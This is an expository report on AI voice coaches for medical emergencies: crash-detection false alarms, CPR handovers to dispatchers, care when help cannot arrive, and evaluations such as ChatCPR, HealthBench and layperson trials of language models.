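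Human dispatchers already accept many false alarms. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* covers calls about 12,653 people with suspected COVID-19. Dispatchers sent an ambulance to 95 percent of those who went on to die or need organ support. For each of these patients, they also sent ambulances to about seven people who did not die or need organ support. Not all of those extra trips were needless, because hospitals admitted about half of everyone who got an ambulance.

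### Crash alerts from ski slopes

Software that calls dispatchers by itself can raise false alarms. Apple's iPhone 14 calls emergency services when its sensors detect something like a severe car crash, and in its first winter, 2022–23, skiers' falls often set off this feature.

The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. The January total was about 17 a day for a team of two call-takers, who looked into every one. They called the phone back, often without an answer, and if they could not reach the owner, ski patrol went to the coordinates. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, told KUNC (2023) that this was "absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it". *This iPhone feature caused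 nearly 300 false emergency calls* (Mendoza, 2023) reports that fire and rescue departments in Nagano, Japan, counted 276 false alarms from skiers in about the same period.

Apple told MacRumors (2023) that it had changed the software to reduce false calls and that the feature had helped save several lives. It was unclear at the time whether the change had worked, because Summit County's calls kept rising but the slopes were also getting busier.

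Some unwanted calls come from phone shortcuts rather than sensors. In *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls*, Foden-Vencil (2023) reports that a state official linked the latest rise to emergency shortcuts on Android phones.

Turning off automatic calls altogether would be a mistake, because they help most when nobody can speak. In January 2026, an iPhone automatically alerted emergency services after a sightseeing helicopter crashed near Mount Aso in Japan, which helped rescuers find the site, according to the OECD's *AI Crash Detection on Smartphones Enables Rapid Rescue After Japan Helicopter Crash* (2026).

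Unlike a crash sensor, an AI coach is already in a conversation, so it can ask "Are you hurt?" before calling for help. If the person says they were skiing, it doesn't need to call. If the person doesn't answer after a serious sign, it should place the call and keep asking. It should also stay on the line to explain to the dispatcher why it called, instead of leaving them with an unanswered phone.

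### Handing over in the middle of CPR

Suppose an AI coach is guiding a woman through chest compressions on her husband when the dispatcher answers. There seem to be no trials of such a handover, so the following procedure is inferred from how dispatchers' calls go.

1. Before the dispatcher speaks, the coach says, "Keep pushing. I'm getting a dispatcher." The woman can stop counting aloud so that the others can hear, but her hands keep moving.
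2. The coach gives the dispatcher the address and says that CPR is in progress.
3. It then reports what someone saw, what the woman has done, and when: "Man, about 60. His wife saw him collapse six minutes ago. Not responding, gasping. She has done compressions for four minutes without a break. No shock yet. The front door is locked."
4. The coach goes on leading until the dispatcher says, "I've got it."
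5. It tells the woman, "Listen to the dispatcher now, and keep pushing," and stops talking.

The report takes about 13 seconds to say. It describes the gasping as an observation, so the dispatcher can judge it, and leaves out the patient's medical history, which can wait. If the dispatch centre can receive text, the coach should also send the report in writing, with clock times.

The dispatcher will probably ask some of the same questions again. The repetition is annoying but does little harm as long as the compressions continue, and it gives the dispatcher a chance to catch the coach's mistakes. The coach can keep a quiet metronome going if the dispatcher wants one. It should stay connected and take the lead again if the call drops.

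The woman should keep pushing until a member of the ambulance crew is kneeling beside her and says they are ready to take over. She should not stop when she hears a siren or when someone in uniform comes through the door. The crew needs to know when he collapsed, when compressions began, and whether he has had any shocks or drugs. If she has tightened a tourniquet or given naloxone, they also need to know when.

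### When the coach and the dispatcher disagree

Once a dispatcher has taken the lead, the layperson should follow the dispatcher. A frightened person who hears contradictory instructions is likely to stop chest compressions to ask which is right. The dispatcher can also send help, knows where the crew is, and may have heard something that the coach missed.

Many disagreements between the coach and the dispatcher don't matter. If the coach has the new American choking sequence and the dispatcher reads out the old one, the coach should keep quiet rather than argue, because either sequence may clear the airway.

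The difficult case is when a dispatcher says to stop compressions because the man is breathing, but the coach hears occasional gasps. The coach should tell the dispatcher, not the wife, what it has observed, without stating a conclusion: "He still isn't responding, and he gasps about every ten seconds." This invites the dispatcher to check again. If the dispatcher repeats the instruction, the coach should defer and keep a record for later review.

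Deferring to the dispatcher will sometimes be wrong. Missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than giving unneeded compressions, and that is a serious argument for letting the coach overrule the dispatcher. But this would only work if the coach were right often enough when the two disagree, and nobody has measured how often current models are. In the Copenhagen trial, more than four in five of the software's alerts were false. Overruling the dispatcher might not even get compressions restarted, since the wife may well trust the human voice. A test with simulated callers could compare the two policies without risk to patients.

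If the call-taker gives no medical instructions, the coach can say, "I can coach CPR while you send the ambulance," and carry on, because the call-taker has not contradicted it.

### When nobody can come

In the ChatGPT Health study, the most urgent answer was "Go to the ER now". Some messages mentioned trouble with transport, which had no significant effect on the rating. That is right for a rating, since the illness is just as urgent. But someone on an island in a storm, with a friend who is struggling to breathe, needs more help than being told to call an ambulance.

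The coach should first make sure that help is out of reach. A phone without a signal may still be able to text emergency services by satellite. A boat has a radio, and a neighbour may have been a nurse. If one of these works, even a short exchange with a doctor can settle what to do overnight. The coach should retry contacting help at set times and have a message ready with the location, the patient's condition and what the patient needs.

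The AI then has to plan for hours of care. Suppose the boats can't leave for ten hours and the friend has asthma that the inhaler only partly relieves. The helper sits the friend upright, follows the friend's own asthma plan if there is one, and counts the doses left in the inhaler. Every 15 minutes at first, the helper writes down the friend's breathing rate and how many words the friend can say in one breath. Repeated notes can show a fall from whole sentences to three or four words, which a single description cannot. ChatGPT Health did not allow for this kind of deterioration.

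The coach should tell the helper in advance what each change in the friend's condition would mean. If the friend gets steadily better, the helper can check less often. If the friend gets worse, the helper sends a distress call by every available means, and a risky crossing that made no sense an hour earlier may now be the better choice.

The phone is probably also the only link to the outside world, so the coach must save the phone's battery. It can have the helper write down the plan, including the danger signs and the time of the next check, and then switch the phone off until that time. If there are two helpers, they should take turns sleeping.

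Cardiac arrest needs a different plan, because no one can do good compressions for ten hours and compressions alone seldom restart a heart. Many wilderness protocols let rescuers stop after about 30 minutes without any sign of life, with exceptions such as severe hypothermia. A coach that only says "continue until help arrives" leaves an exhausted helper, who may be in danger from the cold, to decide alone when to stop. The coach should be able to tell the helper that they have done what could be done and may stop.

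## AI instructions tested against checklists and recorded calls

Researchers can test an AI coach without a patient by scoring its words against a checklist. These tests are cheap and clearly show when the coach has left out a step, but they are much weaker evidence that a frightened person could have followed the instructions.

### Early failures

In February 2023, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana eight spoken questions each about CPR (*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, 2023). Thirteen of the 32 answers were unrelated to CPR, including details of a film called CPR and a link to Colorado Public Radio, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. Nine answers suggested calling emergency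 services. Only four gave spoken CPR instructions, which a rescuer can follow while doing chest compressions.

The researchers also typed the questions into ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. All eight answers were relevant, and six contained CPR instructions. Across all the systems, 17 answers contained instructions, but only six of those gave the compression rate.

A few months later, Alexei Birkun tested whether a chatbot could manage a whole emergency conversation. The dataset *Analysis of performance of the new Bing chatbot* (Birkun, 2024) contains 20 typed dialogues in which he asked Microsoft's chatbot to act as a dispatcher and told it, "My husband collapsed." When it asked about breathing, he answered "He is not breathing" in ten dialogues and "I'm not sure" in the other ten.

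*Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In the ten dialogues with the unsure bystander, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in five and never moved on to CPR in three. It asked whether the husband was breathing, but not whether he was breathing normally, and never asked about a defibrillator. Failing to move on was a serious error because a caller's doubt about breathing is itself a warning sign. The chatbot did better when the bystander was afraid of hurting him, and encouraged her to continue.

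Birkun followed the same script every time, so the differences between dialogues came from the chatbot. If a chatbot fails in three runs out of ten, testing the scenario once will miss the problem 70 percent of the time.

Such failures would have been hard to predict from exam results of the same period. Gendler and colleagues cite a test in which a version of GPT-4 answered 24 of 25 questions correctly on the American Heart Association's basic life support exam. In another test, ChatGPT identified the emergency in 94 percent of its responses but advised calling for help in only 12 of 22. These systems are all now obsolete, but a model could still answer questions about the right steps correctly and fail to mention those steps unprompted.

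### Building ChatCPR

The best-known test of newer systems, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in May 2026, introduced ChatCPR, an open-source AI agent for coaching CPR. Researchers at UC San Diego, the University of Pittsburgh, Johns Hopkins and other institutions built the agent.

The team first tested six general models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mixtral) on simulated emergencies. The patients ranged from toddlers to elderly people, and the scenarios included drowning and collapsing on a jog. John Ayers, one of the study's leaders, describes the two checklists in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*. The "minimally viable" list covers the basics, such as checking whether the patient responds and telling the caller where to press and how fast. The "maximally effective" list adds steps that should improve survival further, such as letting the chest rise fully, fetching an AED and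 keeping a good position.

On average, the models met 90 percent of the basic criteria and 70 percent of the advanced ones. Grok and Claude did best on the basic criteria (97 percent) and Gemini did worst (79 percent). Scores on the advanced criteria ranged from 61 percent for Llama to 75 percent for ChatGPT.

The researchers then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials and CPR guidance, and revised it repeatedly to fix the failures they had seen. It scored 100 percent on both lists in the same scenarios. This is weak evidence of how well it would handle new emergencies, because the team had used those scenarios to find what to fix.

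MedCity News' *ChatGPT Wants to Improve Your Health — ChatCPR Might Actually Save Your Life* reports that the team deliberately used a relatively small, lower-performing language model, and that Ayers thinks the tool could eventually run on a phone without an internet connection, which would be useful on a boat or in a mountain hut. The small model's results suggest that the general models missed advanced steps mostly because nobody had told them to include them. If a weaker model can cover the whole list with good instructions, a stronger one probably can too. The team has published its prompts, so other researchers can test this on current models.

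### Twelve recorded calls

The more important test used a separate set of 12 real 911 calls in which dispatchers had given CPR instructions. The researchers compared the dispatchers' instructions with ChatCPR's without knowing which was which.

| Who gave the instructions | Test | Basic criteria met | Advanced criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | Simulated emergencies | 90% | 70% |
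| ChatCPR | Simulated emergencies | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers | 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR | The same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

ChatCPR's only miss was asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order in one call. If every item applied to every call, the advanced list had between 6 and 16 items, since that single miss lowered the score to 99 percent. The dispatchers would then have left out roughly two to six of them per call. On the basic list, they fell furthest behind in checking whether the patient was awake, giving the first compression instructions, and saying how deep and how fast to push. On the advanced list, the largest gaps concerned the AED, letting the chest rise, and the rescuer's position.

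UC San Diego reports that ChatCPR won every head-to-head comparison. If that means it scored higher than the dispatcher in all 12 calls, an evenly matched system would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing the same. ChatCPR very probably does cover more of the checklist than dispatchers do, but it is harder to tell how much that helps patients.

The general models also averaged higher than the dispatchers, although on a different and probably easier test. An ordinary chatbot might therefore have outscored the dispatchers on the same 12 calls. If so, this kind of checklist may not measure what dispatchers are good at.

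The calls may also not be typical, because the recordings were publicly available and 911 calls often become public because they ended in a remarkable rescue or a scandal. Since the dispatchers had given CPR instructions in every call, the sample leaves out cases like Rena Fleury's, in which nobody recognised the arrest and a second coach might have helped most. It also can't show how often ChatCPR would give CPR instructions for someone who had only fainted.

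The blinding was useful but probably imperfect, because graders could often have guessed which instructions came from the model. Dispatchers repeat themselves, break off and react to noises in the room, while a language model tends to write complete, orderly sentences.

### The caller was answering someone else

The interview *ChatCPR* (Desai, Ayers and Horvat, 2026) describes how the researchers compared what the dispatchers said with what ChatCPR would have said. This method is limited because the caller on the recording can respond only to the dispatcher.

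Recorded callers are responding to the dispatcher, so their answers may not fit ChatCPR's questions. If the dispatcher asks "Is he awake?" when ChatCPR would have asked for the address, the recording supplies only a "no." More seriously, if ChatCPR gives a confusing instruction, the recorded caller keeps following the dispatcher. ChatCPR never has to detect a misunderstanding and try again, so most of the coaching cycle goes untested.

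Nobody performed chest compressions under ChatCPR's guidance, whereas the dispatchers had to get real people to act while also sending an ambulance and listening over whatever line the caller had. The ChatCPR team calls voice activation "where this needs to go", which suggests that the tested version worked from text and did not have to make out words through crying or a bad connection.

ChatCPR gave more complete instructions than the dispatchers did, but it has yet to coach a real rescuer. UC San Diego's headline that the AI coach outperformed dispatchers "in guiding bystander resuscitation" therefore goes too far. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* goes further and places the tool on a timeline of breakthroughs that includes mouth-to-mouth breathing and the public AED. That claim is premature, and it comes from a centre whose own investigators helped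 lead the study.

Desai, Ayers and Horvat call for clinical trials with real callers to find out whether ChatCPR gets compressions started sooner and whether more patients survive. They also want to know how panicked people use it, and what happens when children are screaming in the background. Manikin experiments, in which volunteers follow an AI coach's instructions, can answer some of these questions first without risk to patients.

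### Saying every step and saying it in time

On a checklist, a coach earns credit for each step it mentions, so the 119-word paragraph quoted earlier would score well no matter how long the caller has to wait to hear the word "push".

Suppose coach A mentions all ten items on a checklist and coach B mentions seven, but the caller first hears "push" after 60 seconds from A and 20 seconds from B. The checklist gives A 100 percent and B 70 percent. But at the rate of loss used earlier, A's extra 40 seconds lower the patient's chance of survival by about 0.67 percentage points, or one more death in every 150 arrests. A is better only if the three additional items make up for that. Instructions about hand position might, but advice to interlock the fingers almost certainly would not.

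How much a checklist item delays treatment depends heavily on when the coach says it. Every sentence before the first compression adds delay. Once the caller is pushing, they can listen at the same time, so a reminder to let the chest rise adds almost none. A coach could therefore cover the whole list without losing time by getting the caller to start compressions first and leaving the refinements until later. ChatCPR may well do this, but its percentage scores don't measure timing. Reporting the number of seconds before the first "push" alongside each score would be a simple improvement.

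The wording of instructions can also matter more than how many checklist items they cover. If a checklist requires the coach to state a compression depth, a coach who instead says "push as hard as you can" loses credit despite giving the more effective instruction. A dispatcher may also lose a point for not sending a lone caller to look for an AED, although this omission is sensible because it lets the caller continue compressions.

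Some of the steps that dispatchers left out still matter. People who push hard often need a reminder to let the chest rise between compressions. If dispatchers regularly forget to give it, showing it on their screens would be an easy way to use ChatCPR's strengths, and less risky than letting ChatCPR talk to callers alone.

### What 12 calls can rule out

A missed checklist item is often harmless, and a coach can satisfy every item and still make a dangerous error, such as telling a helper to stop compressions because the patient gasped. Dangerous errors are therefore worth counting separately, but they are probably rare and so hard to find in a small sample.

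Suppose that ChatCPR made no dangerous error in the 12 calls. If its true rate of such errors is p per call, the probability of seeing none in n independent calls is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent one-sided confidence, is the p for which this probability equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 12, p is 0.22, so a coach that makes a dangerous error in 22 percent of calls would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none in 12 calls. For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation of p.

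| Calls with no dangerous error | Highest error rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One dangerous error in the 12 calls would have raised the upper limit for the rate of such errors to 34 percent. The true rate is probably far below either limit, since a system that gives such complete instructions is unlikely to make a dangerous error in one call out of five. But that is a judgement about the system, and it cannot be established from the 12 calls alone.

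Scoring more items per call does not solve the problem. Twelve calls with 20 items each produce 240 marks, but those marks are not independent, because a coach that misunderstands the situation will probably fail several items at once. Running the same 12 calls a hundred times would show whether the coach is consistent, as Birkun's repeated dialogues did, but would add no new callers. The formula also assumes that the calls are a random sample of the ones the coach will face, which public recordings are not.

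Comparing the coach with dispatchers takes even more calls. Researchers would need about 2,300 calls handled by the coach and 2,300 by dispatchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between dangerous-error rates of 2 percent and 1 percent. Dispatch centres have archives of that size, and a language model can work through them quickly. Most of the effort would go into getting permission and having experts check the errors.

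Such a study could also avoid part of the problem with recorded callers if the researchers stopped each recording just before an important decision, for example right after the caller says "he's sort of snoring", and scored only the coach's next sentence. The caller's words up to that point would be real, and nobody would have to make up a reply to the coach. The sample should include cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed and patients who turned out not to be in arrest. This would test the coach's judgement fairly well, but not whether it can keep a person doing compressions for ten minutes.

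### How HealthBench scores an emergency

General health tests also have to turn the quality of an answer into a number. The most widely used is HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and some 48,000 scoring criteria. A language model grades the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

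Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's seven themes. A reply can lose marks for failing to send someone to urgent care, and also for sending someone who does not need it. Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria worth from −10 to +10 points. The score is

score = points earned / total of the positive points

and the grader raises any negative result to zero.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a clinician writes about a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood clots poorly. The patient has a large bleed into a joint, and blood pressure is still falling despite clotting treatment. The rubric gives up to 25 points: 10 for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 if the reply never tells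 the user to get emergency help. Ravichandran and colleagues scored the first reply below, and the others are hypothetical.

| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids, but no dose and no call for help | −10 + 7 = −3 | 0 |
| Fluids and a dose, but no call for help | −10 + 7 + 8 = 5 | 0.20 |
| Fluids, with a call for help in the last sentence | 7 | 0.28 |
| An early call for help and nothing else | 10 | 0.40 |

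This rubric rightly rewards calling for help early. A reply that tells the user to call for help late scores 10 points lower than one that does so at once, and a reply that leaves it out scores 20 points lower. For coaching untrained people, this is clearly better than a checklist that only records whether a step appears.

Other rubrics are more lenient. In a second example, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse quickly and losing oxygen. The reply never advises emergency care and loses 5 points for that, but it earns 5 for being relevant and not asking unnecessary questions, for a score of 0.5. That score is too high for a reply whose omission could kill the patient.

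Both replies came from DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by the company where Ravichandran and colleagues work. They report that it scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The examples may come from an earlier version than the one tested. Still, a model can have a high average score and leave out the call for help, because it can make up the lost points on hundreds of conversations about diets and lab results.

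HealthBench also grades one reply at the end of each conversation, so it can show whether a model advises calling an ambulance, but not whether the model then checks that someone has called one.

### What current models score

Recent scores mostly come from HealthBench Professional, a newer test. At the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI published these results, which it had adjusted for the length of the replies:

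| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

The ranking in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is not very reliable. OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench values later that month because of a misconfiguration, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the same misconfiguration may also have affected the 63.4 percent figure. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists a self-reported score of 66.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, five points higher than OpenAI measured for that model. That difference is larger than the gap between the top three models in the table.

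HealthBench Professional tests how well models help clinicians, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence that a model can coach a layperson. The original HealthBench is closer to the task because many of its users are laypeople. According to LLMReference's *HealthBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored between 55.8 and 57.0 out of 100 on the full test. These scores are averages across all themes. A separate score for emergency referral would be much more useful to anyone building a coach.

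OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports one comparison that comes nearer to that. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, across 3,500 reviewed responses. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than the physicians who wrote answers. This is encouraging for written advice, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and it did not test live phone instructions like those a dispatcher gives.

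The length of the replies shows that these tests are still far from coaching. LLMReference reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, with replies averaging 1,751 characters. That is roughly 290 words, or almost two minutes when read aloud. By then, a caller to a high-performing dispatch centre should have been doing compressions for nearly half a minute.

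## What happens when untrained people follow the guidance

Checklists and benchmarks assess what a coach says, but researchers have to run experiments with people to find out what an untrained person does in response. The results so far are poor enough that the main US guideline advises laypeople against using cognitive aids during resuscitation.

### The advice against cognitive aids

The advice comes from *Part 12* (2025), the training section of the American Heart Association's guidelines. It accepts cognitive aids for professionals but rates their use by lay rescuers as "no benefit", based on ten small simulation studies. *Cognitive Aids used in Resuscitation* (Nabecker, Nation and colleagues, 2023), a draft recommendation for ILCOR, describes nine of these studies, including a chatbot study, *Can a voice assistant help bystanders save lives?* (Otero-Agra, Jorge-Soto and colleagues, 2022).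 The tenth appears to be a checklist trial from 1997.

| Study | Aid | What improved | Delay reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, 1997 | Long or short checklist | Procedure (long list only), not CPR quality | No |
| Ertl, 2007 | Handheld computer with speech recognition | Skills score | No |
| Zanner, 2007 | Phone app with yes-or-no questions | Nothing significant | No |
| Choa, 2009 | Phone animation | Following the protocol | No |
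| Paal, 2012 | Phone app with a metronome | Following the protocol | Emergency call and compressions |
| Rössler, 2013 | Flowchart | Less time without compressions | Compressions |
| Hawkes, 2015 | Phone guide for infants | Following the protocol | No |
| Hunt, 2015 | Voice-activated guide with video | Ratio of compressions to breaths | Compressions |
| Otero-Agra, 2022 | Chatbot | No comparison group | No comparison group |
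| Zhou, 2023 | Instruction card for an AED | Order of steps, time to shock | No |

Most of the aids helped people follow the protocol. But in three trials with 255 participants in total, people with an aid took longer to call for help or start compressions. The American Heart Association puts these delays at 30 to 70 seconds and judges that they outweigh the gains. If survival falls at the rate used earlier, such a delay would lower a 10 percent chance of survival by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

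That judgement is sound for rescuers who would have started CPR anyway. But an aid may also prompt bystanders who would otherwise have done nothing. The simulations could hardly measure this, because volunteers who find a manikin on the floor know that the researchers expect them to do something. Suppose half of all bystanders would start CPR unaided, and that CPR saves five extra people per 100 arrests. An aid that delays this half by 30 seconds would have to get another 5 bystanders in every 100 to start CPR to make up for the lives lost to the delay. If the delay were 70 seconds, it would have to get another 12 to start.

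We can also learn little about today's AI systems from this evidence. In the published review, *Cognitive aids used in simulated resuscitation*, Nabecker, Nation and colleagues (2024) analysed printed cards and interactive software together, although they note that the two might perform differently. They found no study of a cognitive aid in a real cardiac arrest, and only one study of a chatbot.

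### A chatbot guides CPR

Otero-Agra and colleagues ran that study in Spain in September 2021, before today's language models. Their chatbot recognised speech but followed a fixed flowchart. Twenty-one students and graduates with no life support training, typically aged 25, were tested on a manikin. They started the chatbot by saying "I need help". It talked them through checking for a response and breathing, had them call 112, the European emergency number, and then coached them through two minutes of chest compressions.

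Otero-Agra and colleagues report that every participant made the call and did compressions. Sixty-two percent put their hands in the right place. The median compression depth was 42 mm, well short of 50 mm, and a third of participants reached the manikin software's mark for high-quality CPR. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether participants would have done better or worse alone.

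One easily fixed fault was the compression rate. Only one participant (5 percent) kept at least 70 percent of their compressions within the recommended 100 to 120 a minute. The metronome was set to 100, the bottom of that range, so anyone who fell slightly behind it was too slow. The researchers suggest 110, which also worked better in the comparison of metronome speeds described earlier.

The first compression came after a median of 158 seconds, close to the 150 seconds that US standards allow dispatchers and much shorter than the 240 seconds in the Swedish audit. However, the comparison favors the chatbot because the volunteers knew a collapse was coming and had the chatbot ready.

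### The Red Cross exception

The American Red Cross' *Manikin Fidelity in Resuscitation Education*, a guideline page that also covers cognitive aids, uses much the same evidence to reach a different conclusion. It says laypeople may reasonably use an aid if no dispatcher can give CPR instructions, as long as they keep delay to a minimum. It reports that only slightly more than half of US emergency call centres give such instructions. It adds that public AEDs already talk people through CPR, and that if aids were forbidden, someone who has forgotten the steps could fail to act.

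The Red Cross gives more weight to how much the aids improved performance. In Hunt's trial, 94 percent of people with the aid used the right ratio of compressions to breaths, compared with 27 percent without it. In Paal's, 44 percent of people with the aid compressed at the right rate, compared with 14 percent without it. The largest difference was in Rössler's flowchart trial, where 92 percent of people with the flowchart made an emergency call and got an AED, compared with 5 percent without it.

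The last result would probably be weaker in real life, because people usually do call an ambulance when a relative collapses, and some of the volunteers may have seen no point in a pretend call. If it did hold fully, it would justify a long delay, since a late call is far better than none. Other gains matter less than they seem to. For example, opening the airway and giving breaths in the right ratio add little when an untrained helper gives an adult compressions alone.

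The two organisations disagree less than their wording suggests. The American Heart Association compares using an aid with using none, and the American Red Cross allows an aid only when the layperson would otherwise have no guidance. Neither suggests using an app instead of a dispatcher. The Red Cross reports a delay of 80 seconds in Hunt's trial, which is longer than the range in the American Heart Association's guideline, so aids may cause slightly more delay than the guideline states.

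### Whether a talking coach is more like an app or a dispatcher

Like an app, a talking AI coach can help only if somebody thinks of it, finds the phone and opens it. Like a dispatcher, it can listen, keep the user's hands free, and choose the next instruction based on the last answer. Hunt's voice-activated guide still had an 80-second delay, so speech alone does not make an aid fast.

Four measurements would show which comparison fits:

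- The time from the collapse to the first compression, including the time spent finding and opening the coach.
- The time from the collapse to the emergency call.
- The share of mistakes that the helper corrects after the coach speaks. Recorded prompts can correct only the mistakes their designers expected.
- The time that the helper's hands are still while the coach talks or works out a reply.

If an AI coach matches a dispatcher on all four, the guideline's objection to cognitive aids no longer applies. If the coach corrects mistakes well but starts a minute late, it suits people who cannot reach a dispatcher, and the Red Cross exception is the right policy.

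A trial of this kind needs a group coached by real dispatchers. MedPath's *Quality of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Guided by AED vs Telephone-assistance* describes a suitable design, with 42 untrained volunteers randomly assigned to follow either an AED's voice or a dispatcher. Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, lists outcomes that include how many people started CPR, how fast and deep they pushed, and how long they kept going during a nine-minute simulation. Researchers could add one group coached only by an AI and another in which the AI hands over to a dispatcher. Otero-Agra and colleagues planned to compare a direct emergency call with a call plus their chatbot.

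### When people consult a language model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment on laypeople using language models for urgent decisions. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read medical scenarios and treated them as their own, such as a sudden, severe headache during a night at the cinema. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered, but performed no physical task. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

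The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a further test, a language model played the patient and consulted the same models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A language model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

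The right-hand column matters more for coaching, because a helper can do the right thing without naming the illness. Even when the models had all the facts, they chose the wrong action more than four times in ten, so better communication alone would not have made them safe guides to how urgently someone needed care. However, the data are from August to October 2024, and current models are considerably stronger.

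### Information lost in both directions

Part of the loss occurred because people gave the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important details. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Across the whole experiment, the models named a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they were given the full scenario.

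People also missed correct suggestions from the models. A relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of conversations, but fewer than 34.5 percent of final answers included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

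The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a person in Britain part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, also found no benefit from a language model. Laypeople judged urgency correctly 54.8 percent of the time before using it and 54.2 percent afterwards. With a symptom-checking app, accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. Such apps usually ask a fixed series of questions and end with one recommendation, which would reduce the information lost in both directions between user and app. But the researchers had picked a high-performing app, so the improvement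 may instead have come from better advice.

A coach can avoid some of these failures by asking for one observation at a time and giving one instruction instead of a list of possibilities. This is an advantage over the open-ended chats in Bean's experiment. But Bean's participants were calm and had time to reread the answers. Bean and colleagues note that they did not test people under stress, and they recommend increasingly realistic tests once models succeed with written scenarios.

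Their experiment also weakens the case for relying on simulated callers. A language model playing the patient attempted each combination of model and scenario ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, it chose the right action either every time or never, while real people varied much more. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get right. Simulated callers are still a cheap way to find a coach's mistakes, but they cannot show how often people will manage to follow its guidance.

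### Few new results with newer models

Apparently nobody has repeated Bean's experiment with 2026 models. The closest paper on the subject is *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), which coins the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what patients first say and what a model needs to know. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper tests whether models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask the key questions first and correct unsafe plans, with and without a short added instruction. This is a useful test of how well a model gathers information, but it does not show what people do with the answer.

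A much larger trial with real people finished in July 2025. It planned to enroll 6,360 adults in China (Syfrah, 2025). Participants made a decision about a short medical scenario, consulted either the language model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then decided again. No results seem to be public.

Newer models probably miss less of what the person knows, because they are better at asking follow-up questions. It is harder to guess how much of their advice the person misses. A more capable model may give clearer advice, but it may also give longer answers with more possibilities to choose from.

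### From manikins to real calls

A sensible programme would test an AI coach in three stages and move to the next only if the results justify the added risk.

| Stage | What happens | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manikin trial | Untrained people follow the coach's instructions | Adequate compressions in the first five minutes after the collapse |
| Silent running | The coach processes real calls, but nobody hears it | Share of calls in which it would have given a dangerous instruction |
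| Field trial | A computer assigns real calls to the coach or to usual care | Survival to hospital discharge |

The manikin outcome depends on both how soon someone starts compressions and how well they do them, which the guideline had to weigh against each other. Over five minutes, someone who starts after 60 seconds has 240 seconds left for compressions, while someone who starts 70 seconds later has 170 and needs 41 percent more adequate compressions per minute to reach the same total.

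Participants in a trial should resemble real callers, who are often the patient's husband or wife, so many should be over 60. The phone should start in a pocket or another room. An actor can cry and interrupt while a television plays, and some manikins should lie on a bed or against a wall. Researchers should test each language separately, with native speakers who have different accents, because good average results could hide a failure in one language.

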